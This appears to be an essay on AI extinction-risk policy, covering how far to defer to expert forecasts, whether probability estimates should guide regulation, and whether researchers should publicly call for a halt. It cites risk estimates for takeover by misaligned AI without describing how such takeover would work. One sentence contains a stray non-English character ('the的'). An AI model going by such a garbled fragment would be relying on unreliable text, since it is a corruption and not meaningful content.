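There is a good case for deferring to experts completely. If a doctor diagnoses appendicitis, a patient who averages that opinion with his own guess will usually do worse than one who accepts it. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace a layperson's reasons, not be added to them.

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objects that someone who had set aside all his own reasons could not notice when an authority said something outrageous. She would treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are strong evidence but not the only evidence. A layperson can also ask advisers to explain themselves, and so learn something even when they disagree.

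Lackey's view fits AI risk better, because people who wanted to defer would first have to decide to whom. Averaging the experts' estimates still leaves a choice, because the same estimates can support a case for or against a halt depending on how they are combined. The two groups in FRI's 2023 study ended at 20% and 0.12%. The ordinary average is about 10%, the level of extinction risk that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer because it treats a tenfold difference the same way at any level, is about 1.5%.

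Outsiders should give a lot of weight to AI researchers' judgement on what models can do and how quickly methods are improving, and to arms control specialists' judgement on how states have hidden weapons programmes. They should also listen to experts' reasoning about the risk of extinction and the prospects for an unprecedented treaty, but they needn't accept the experts' numerical estimates.

### Whether the numbers should guide policy

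Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. Insurers use past cases, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can use physics to work out how often very large asteroids should hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which may be no better than a guess.

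A good forecasting record doesn't show that the guess is reliable, because the usual ways of scoring forecasts hardly detect exaggerated small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two differ on only one forecast in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point, so luck on the other forecasts hides the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

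This argument is convincing about the choice between 0.01% and 1%. It is less relevant to someone who estimates 20%, because a forecaster who kept giving 20% to things that never happened would soon have a bad record. But nobody has a set of similar events from which to build a track record for estimates of this risk at that level.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their estimates of the risk. They advise governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and not to restrict AI development. Narayanan doesn't object to forecasting in general. He co-wrote the paper on FRI's expert panel, and he and Kapoor think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects could be useful.

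A product manager at Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities let people see who is consistently right about AI progress. That is true, but FRI's scores suggest that a good record on AI progress won't show who is right about extinction.

Bengio agrees that experts' numbers are not enough to decide policy, though he thinks their intuition is worth something. He still favours precaution, arguing that when so much is at stake and nobody has a reliable method of control, people should want very strong evidence of safety before going ahead. He denies that this is like Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss makes even the tiniest probability decisive. In his view, 5% isn't tiny and the loss needn't be infinite.

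The two sides mainly disagree about who has to prove what. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase it. The reader also thought that a policy should do some good if the risk turns out to be high, not only if it is negligible. Both points seem right. But Bengio's argument is incomplete as well. A halt could bring dangers of its own, such as strikes on data centres or governments that never give up their new powers, and precaution alone doesn't determine which danger to guard against.

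Another reader pointed out that someone who gives a 2% risk may do so because he expects governments to step in. The risk without a deal could then be far higher, and the low number would be no reason to reject one. People can easily ask how likely an asteroid impact is if nobody tries to prevent it, but there is no such baseline for AI because developers try to make their products controllable anyway. Most surveys therefore don't ask for the number needed in the calculation at the start of this section.

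Governments can still ask how much their choice depends on the risk. If registering large chip clusters is worthwhile at a risk of either 0.4% or 20%, they don't have to decide which forecasters to believe. Deciding on a halt is harder, because a reasonable person could think its drawbacks outweigh its benefits at 0.4% but want it immediately at 20%.

Calculating the expected number of lives saved doesn't settle this. In a world of eight billion people, a 15% chance of halving the superforecasters' 0.38% risk would save over two million lives on average. Bengio would probably see that as a good reason to try. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the calculation still rests on a guess rather than evidence.

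### Why an infeasible treaty doesn't make AI safer

In the calculation, the chance of adoption affects only how much a deal would help. If governments are certain to refuse every deal, the risk is still 40%. So it is a mistake to conclude, as people sometimes do, that the danger can't be that serious because governments will never agree to a deal.

Political failure could increase the risk. If the United States and China can't cooperate, their companies will probably race harder and spend less time on safety. Government inaction would be reassuring only if officials had studied the danger carefully and found it small. Many of the security professionals in the 2026 survey said officials lacked the technical knowledge to do that.

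Some evidence suggests that people make this mistake. Psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) gave American Republicans the same forecast of global warming with one of two possible remedies. The forecast was accepted by 22% when the remedy was government regulation and by 55% when it relied on the free market. An AI researcher who hates the idea of inspectors in the laboratory, or a diplomat who sees no hope of a treaty, might doubt the risk for a similar reason.

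A real danger makes a treaty more likely only if leaders come to believe the danger is real, and they may not do so in time. Some people are therefore wrong to assume that governments must eventually act because the danger is so great.

Feasibility matters for deciding what to do. A halt that governments are certain to refuse achieves nothing, however safe it would be, and people who spend years on it could have worked on something else. But the chance of adoption depends partly on how many people ask for a deal, and officials who keep hearing from experts that nobody will sign have less reason to try.

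## What experts should recommend when the safest option looks out of reach

Suppose an AI researcher thinks a halt would be the safest policy, but sees only a 5% chance that governments will adopt one. If an official asks for advice, the researcher could recommend the halt, a weaker deal that looks attainable, or both. Even people who agree about the danger are strongly divided over which is right.

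### A petition and an asymmetry

A volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, wrote on LessWrong about meeting a former MIRI researcher while handing out flyers. The researcher was very worried about extinction but declined to sign the group's petition because a shutdown didn't seem feasible. This confused the volunteer, who saw little connection between whether a shutdown is feasible and whether to call for one.

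The volunteer argued that the two ways of being misheard aren't equally harmful. Someone who favours caution and hears "shut it down" will move towards more caution, while someone who favours a shutdown and hears "proceed with caution" will move towards less. Many people who argue against a shutdown want superintelligence soon, and a listener can easily mistake a researcher who only doubts that a shutdown is politically possible for one of them. So the volunteer asked such researchers to say, every time, that they would prefer a shutdown if they thought it could happen. One commenter who expects governments to refuse a shutdown agreed, since saying this takes only a moment.

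Whether the argument holds depends on what the listeners already think. "Proceed with caution" moves someone who wanted no limits towards caution, while "shut it down" may put that person off entirely. Most American voters already lean towards caution, judging by the polls, so the volunteer is probably right in their case. A researcher who has ten minutes with an administration that promises never to "stifle" AI might do better to ask for inspections.

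The volunteer also pointed out that if a campaign for a shutdown fails, people can fall back on the other plans, whereas if the other plans fail, people may die. That's true, but a failed campaign can use up money and goodwill that the other plans need.

A simpler reason to state the preferred option is that an official who hears only "require more testing" can't tell whether the researcher thinks testing is enough or has given up on anything stronger. The official may also know more about the politics. If the researcher leaves out a halt because it has a 5% chance of being adopted, an official who knows the president is considering one won't hear from the researcher that it would be safest. Officials may also weaken the advice for political reasons after the researcher has already done so.

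### How feasibility depends on what people say

In *Political Feasibility: A Conceptual Exploration*, the philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith (2012) distinguish hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, rule a proposal out. Soft constraints, such as institutions, culture and economic conditions, only make success less likely, and they can change. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith therefore treat most political feasibility as a matter of degree, measured by how likely people are to succeed if they try.

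The condition "if they try" matters. One researcher might reach 5% by combining a 10% chance that governments seriously attempt a halt with a 50% chance that the attempt succeeds. Another might reach 5% by assuming that governments will certainly try and almost certainly fail. Researchers can do little about the second kind of 5%, but what they say in public could affect the first. Gilabert has argued elsewhere that people can have "dynamic duties" to make a just outcome more feasible when it is out of reach today.

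In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau apply a similar idea to people who work at AI companies because they hope to make AI safer. Many of these people would prefer a ban on AGI to the present race, and Bagiński and Buteau want them to say so publicly.

Experts can stay silent because other experts are silent. In a reply to *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, an Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable wrote that stopping all progress in AI capabilities for a few decades would be a substantial improvement. The employee would probably quit if large fractions of people at other companies felt the same way, but doesn't believe enough of them do. If people at other companies are quiet for the same reason, they may all be wrong about each other. If 200 researchers would each speak out only after 20 others had, none of them would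 go first, and an official looking for their support wouldn't find any.

Someone who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made the same point about officials in that discussion. Policymakers look to the companies for signs of danger, and the co-author thought they notice the difference between "there's lots of risk" and "please shut everyone down, including us". Several elected officials had reportedly remarked that the companies weren't saying the second. The co-author thought that even 12 respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say.

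Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, was sceptical because Geoffrey Hinton already says such things, and Nanda would have been shocked if more than 50 of the companies' thousands of employees joined Hinton. He thought officials would still see experts who disagree. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter shows that employees will sign a public statement in large numbers when the request is modest, but it asked for much less than a halt, so it doesn't prove Nanda wrong.

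But the author's case doesn't depend on a halt being feasible, because governments that understood the danger would probably respond better in other ways, even without a treaty.

### The case for holding back

Nanda grants that a ban might be good in theory, but he doesn't think it is "remotely politically tractable", and he expects governments to implement it badly even if some key people support it. He also doesn't think alignment is so hard that every plan short of a ban is doomed. He believes he does more good through his research and his influence inside the company, and that a public call for a ban would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues he needs to persuade. To change their minds, he would rather circulate a memo and share examples of current AI behaving in frightening ways. The book's author agreed that this may work better for a researcher few people have heard of.

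They disagreed more sharply about interviews. Nanda expects a company to stop letting employees talk to the media if they cause it trouble, and he thinks audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company is holding something back. The author replied that if a company won't let its alignment researchers mention in passing that stopping would be better, the researchers should consider leaving and saying why, because companies use alignment research to justify continuing. Nanda admits that some people may draw wrong conclusions from his own interviews. That seems a serious drawback of such interviews, because listeners who know that a speaker is holding back still can't tell what the speaker left out.

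Holden Karnofsky makes the best-known case for being strategic. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, which his wife co-founded. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers soon built sufficiently advanced AI with roughly the methods of the time. He would have had the world pause if it were up to him, but he was much less sure about a partial pause, since a badly designed one could do harm. He therefore worked on responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to pause if it can't handle the dangers its tests reveal. He considered them a good compromise with people who were less worried than he was, and thought this kind of compromise was the most likely to produce progress.

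A critic objected that this ignored everyone more worried than Karnofsky. By the same reasoning, the critic could call a global limit on compute a compromise with everyone who disagreed with it. A campaigner for a halt added that Amodei had used the policies to make a moratorium look extreme. If so, recommending these weaker policies made a moratorium harder to get.

The record since then doesn't clearly favour either side. Anthropic loosened its policy in 2026. One defender of the approach conceded that some of its original hopes now looked untenable, because there had been far less political will to slow AI than supporters expected. But the defender took this as even stronger evidence against campaigning for an immediate pause. That's a fair inference about the halt, but the lack of political will should also make people less confident that weaker measures are attainable.

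Campaigning for a halt also takes time that could go to safety work. Karnofsky told Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in 2025 that this work had changed from frustrating conceptual arguments into concrete engineering problems, where people can tell whether they have succeeded. A researcher with the right skills could give up a lot of useful work for a campaign that fails.

Experts also have to consider their credibility. One LessWrong commenter thinks Yudkowsky's near-certainty about disaster has led even sophisticated readers to reply that alignment is possible, when they should be discussing how likely it is. A contributor to a 2023 debate on pausing AI worried that strong public pressure would make companies put their effort into looking safe. Scott Alexander's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes two theories of persuasion. Incrementalists think a moderate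 tone keeps industry and government listening. MIRI thinks the public is sick of carefully tested language and might turn against AI if someone stated the case plainly. Both could be right, since the first theory is about industry and government and the second is about the public.

But people can be too careful about what they say in public. In early 2020 the journalist Kelsey Piper was more worried about the coronavirus in private than her articles suggested. She later wrote that she deeply regretted not telling her readers sooner what she had told her family.

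### Asking now or saving the request

Some researchers want a pause later and fear that calling for one too early will make it harder to achieve. One who signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause now thinks the letter was a bit premature. Stronger evidence of misalignment may come later, and by then AI systems could do some of the safety research during a pause. People who saw the first call as a false alarm might ignore the next one.

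Davidson, who raised the dry tinder objection to Plan A, has usually thought that advocates have limited influence to use in pushing for a pause. He hesitates to say "pause now" because he thinks another policy might work much better. But he sees merit in the reply that arguing over the exact date could make any pause less likely, and he supports efforts to bring one closer.

In the same discussion, someone suggested that a later pause could plausibly do ten times as much good as one now. If so, and if asking today gives a 2% chance of an immediate pause, that chance is worth only as much as raising the chance of a later pause by 0.2 percentage points. The early request would then matter mainly for its effect on the later pause. It could make that pause more likely by building support and inspection systems, or less likely by using up people's patience. Nobody has good evidence on which it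 would do, but inspection systems take time to build, so somebody has to ask for those early.

### MacAskill, Bensinger and the book

In September 2025, William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, posted a short review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He called the book's policy proposal extremely unlikely to happen and possibly harmful if governments carried it out badly, since stopping the leading developers would let others catch up. He also thought it distracted from concrete measures people could take now.

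Rob Bensinger of MIRI took this to mean that MacAskill wanted governments to sit back and let companies race. Bensinger argued that this approach would go well only if alignment turned out to be fairly easy, progress stayed gradual and every leading company was careful. He didn't see how anyone could be more than 90% sure of all that, which left at least a 10% chance of ruin. He wrote that nobody would put their family on a plane with those odds unless they were desperate, and then they would say so loudly.

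MacAskill replied that Bensinger had misunderstood him. He said he wanted society to have the option of slowing AI down and had already written about the need to slow an intelligence explosion. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1% to 10%, and favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, with many measures that each help a little. If five measures each removed a tenth of the remaining risk, a 10% risk would fall to about 5.9%.

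MacAskill feared that the book's readers would neglect these easier measures, accept a dangerous concentration of AI development, or give up. He described a potential donor who took the danger very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. But the donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, considered that a dumb idea that would never happen, and was annoyed to keep hearing it. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's article in Time was a big reason for this view, but added that such effects don't justify misleading people about one's views.

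MacAskill accepted some of the criticism. He agreed that he had worded a sentence about compute governance badly, and that readers who didn't know his other work could have missed how alarmed he was. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, thought the review was clear enough and that Bensinger had misread it. Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident, but still expected most readers to think MacAskill opposed things he supports.

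Bensinger's misreading is good evidence for the PauseAI volunteer's worry, though it is only one case. He works on AI risk full time, and he still mistook doubts about a ban for opposition to almost any slowdown. The donor story, also a single case, is evidence for the opposite worry, that a call for a halt can discredit related proposals.

MacAskill said he was fairly agnostic about whether to speed AI up or slow it down at present, and leaned slightly towards speeding it up, so he wasn't hiding a preference for a halt. His main disagreement with MIRI is about the risk. A commenter who thinks extinction is the likely outcome replied that MacAskill's easier measures would not bring the risk below 50%, and so weren't wins. More candour would have revealed this disagreement sooner but not settled it.

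Bensinger later complained that Amodei and some people around Open Philanthropy pursue alignment unless someone proves it can't work, but dismiss international cooperation without proof that it can. Shlegeris replied that this was somewhat fair to Anthropic's leaders but wrong about the Open Philanthropy staff he knew, and Bensinger apologised for his wording. Alexander answered that every available strategy is unlikely to work, so people should pursue several and stop attacking each other's. People who call a halt infeasible can still use Bensinger's complaint to check whether they hold alignment to the same standard.

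### Whether to start what one may not finish

*Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) gives a standard philosophical example of this problem. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a new book and is the best person to do it. If he accepts, he is able to write the review, but he would keep putting it off and never finish. If he declines, someone less qualified will write an adequate one.

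Jackson and Pargetter say he ought to decline, because what he should do now depends on what he would actually do later. This view is called actualism. Possibilists say he ought to accept, because he is able to accept and then write the review, and laziness is no excuse. Both views have an awkward result. If he follows the possibilists' advice, he will accept and then not write the review. Under actualism, he escapes a duty by being unreliable.

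Governments considering a halt are in a similar position. Suppose a halt is worth 10 if they keep it and nothing if they sign it and then abandon it, while a weaker deal, which they would keep, is worth 5. An actualist would tell them to sign the halt only if they were more than 50% likely to keep it. Unlike the professor's failure, theirs is uncertain, so much of the practical disagreement is about how likely they are to keep a halt.

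Jackson and Pargetter also hold that the professor ought to accept *and* write the review, even though he ought not to accept. These judgements are consistent because the first is about the whole course of action and the second is about its first step. A researcher can likewise tell governments both that they ought to sign a halt and keep to it, and that they shouldn't sign one they will drop in two years.

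The researcher's choice differs from the professor's because the的 expected failure is someone else's. Even a possibilist could agree that a doctor may prescribe a weaker drug because the patient won't take the stronger one. In the same way, it can be right for a researcher to plan around a government's refusal. But the government can't use its own refusal as an excuse. An official who says a halt is impossible because his own government would never agree is reasoning like the professor, who uses his own habits as an excuse.

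### Giving three separate answers

A researcher could avoid much of this confusion by stating separately what the risk requires, what governments will probably do, and what would be acceptable in the meantime. For example, a researcher might write, "A halt would reduce the risk most. I don't expect governments to agree to one soon. Until they do, I would support registering large chip clusters, but I'd oppose a declared pause that nobody can check."

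Paul Christiano gave the first two of these answers in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He wrote that a long, well-enforced global pause, including limits on hardware, could significantly reduce risk if the world were united in wanting to minimise it. But he added that the world wasn't united and the policy would have other significant drawbacks.

The third answer may be easier to agree on than people expect. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says research should focus mainly on ensuring humanity can restrict dangerous AI, or even halt it, if the political will appears. MacAskill also wants the option to slow down, and Davidson wants to bring a pause closer. All three could support much of the same preparation.

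This approach would also have given the former MIRI researcher a statement to sign, because saying that coordination to stop the race would be better, if governments could manage it, requires no forecast. Someone defending such statements on LessWrong pointed to the one-sentence warning about extinction that many AI scientists signed in 2023. That warning proposed no date or policy, so it isn't out of date, and people still use it to show officials that the concern is serious.

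But three answers are harder to convey than one. When a reader asked Karnofsky to put his preference for a pause at the top of an article promoting responsible scaling policies, the organisation behind the article made some edits in that direction, the main one in a footnote. A busy official may likewise remember only the chip registry. The researcher can help by putting the risk judgement first and repeating it, but can't control what a journalist quotes.

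Saying what would be acceptable also weakens a negotiating position. Companies that oppose any limits can treat the registry as the most they will have to concede, and quote the researcher in support. Campaigners often ask for more than they expect to get for this reason. An adviser whom officials trust to be frank can't do the same without losing that trust, so advisers and campaigners may reasonably speak differently.

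Predicting that the safest option won't happen can also do harm. If every expert adds that prediction, officials hear a consensus that nobody has tested. Experts would do better to estimate the chance of success if governments seriously tried, and leave whether they will try to people who study governments.

Some researchers can't give the first answer without risking their position. According to Nanda, an employee who gave it in interviews might lose permission to do interviews. Officials who want to know what AI companies' safety staff think will therefore have to ask them privately or protect those who speak publicly.
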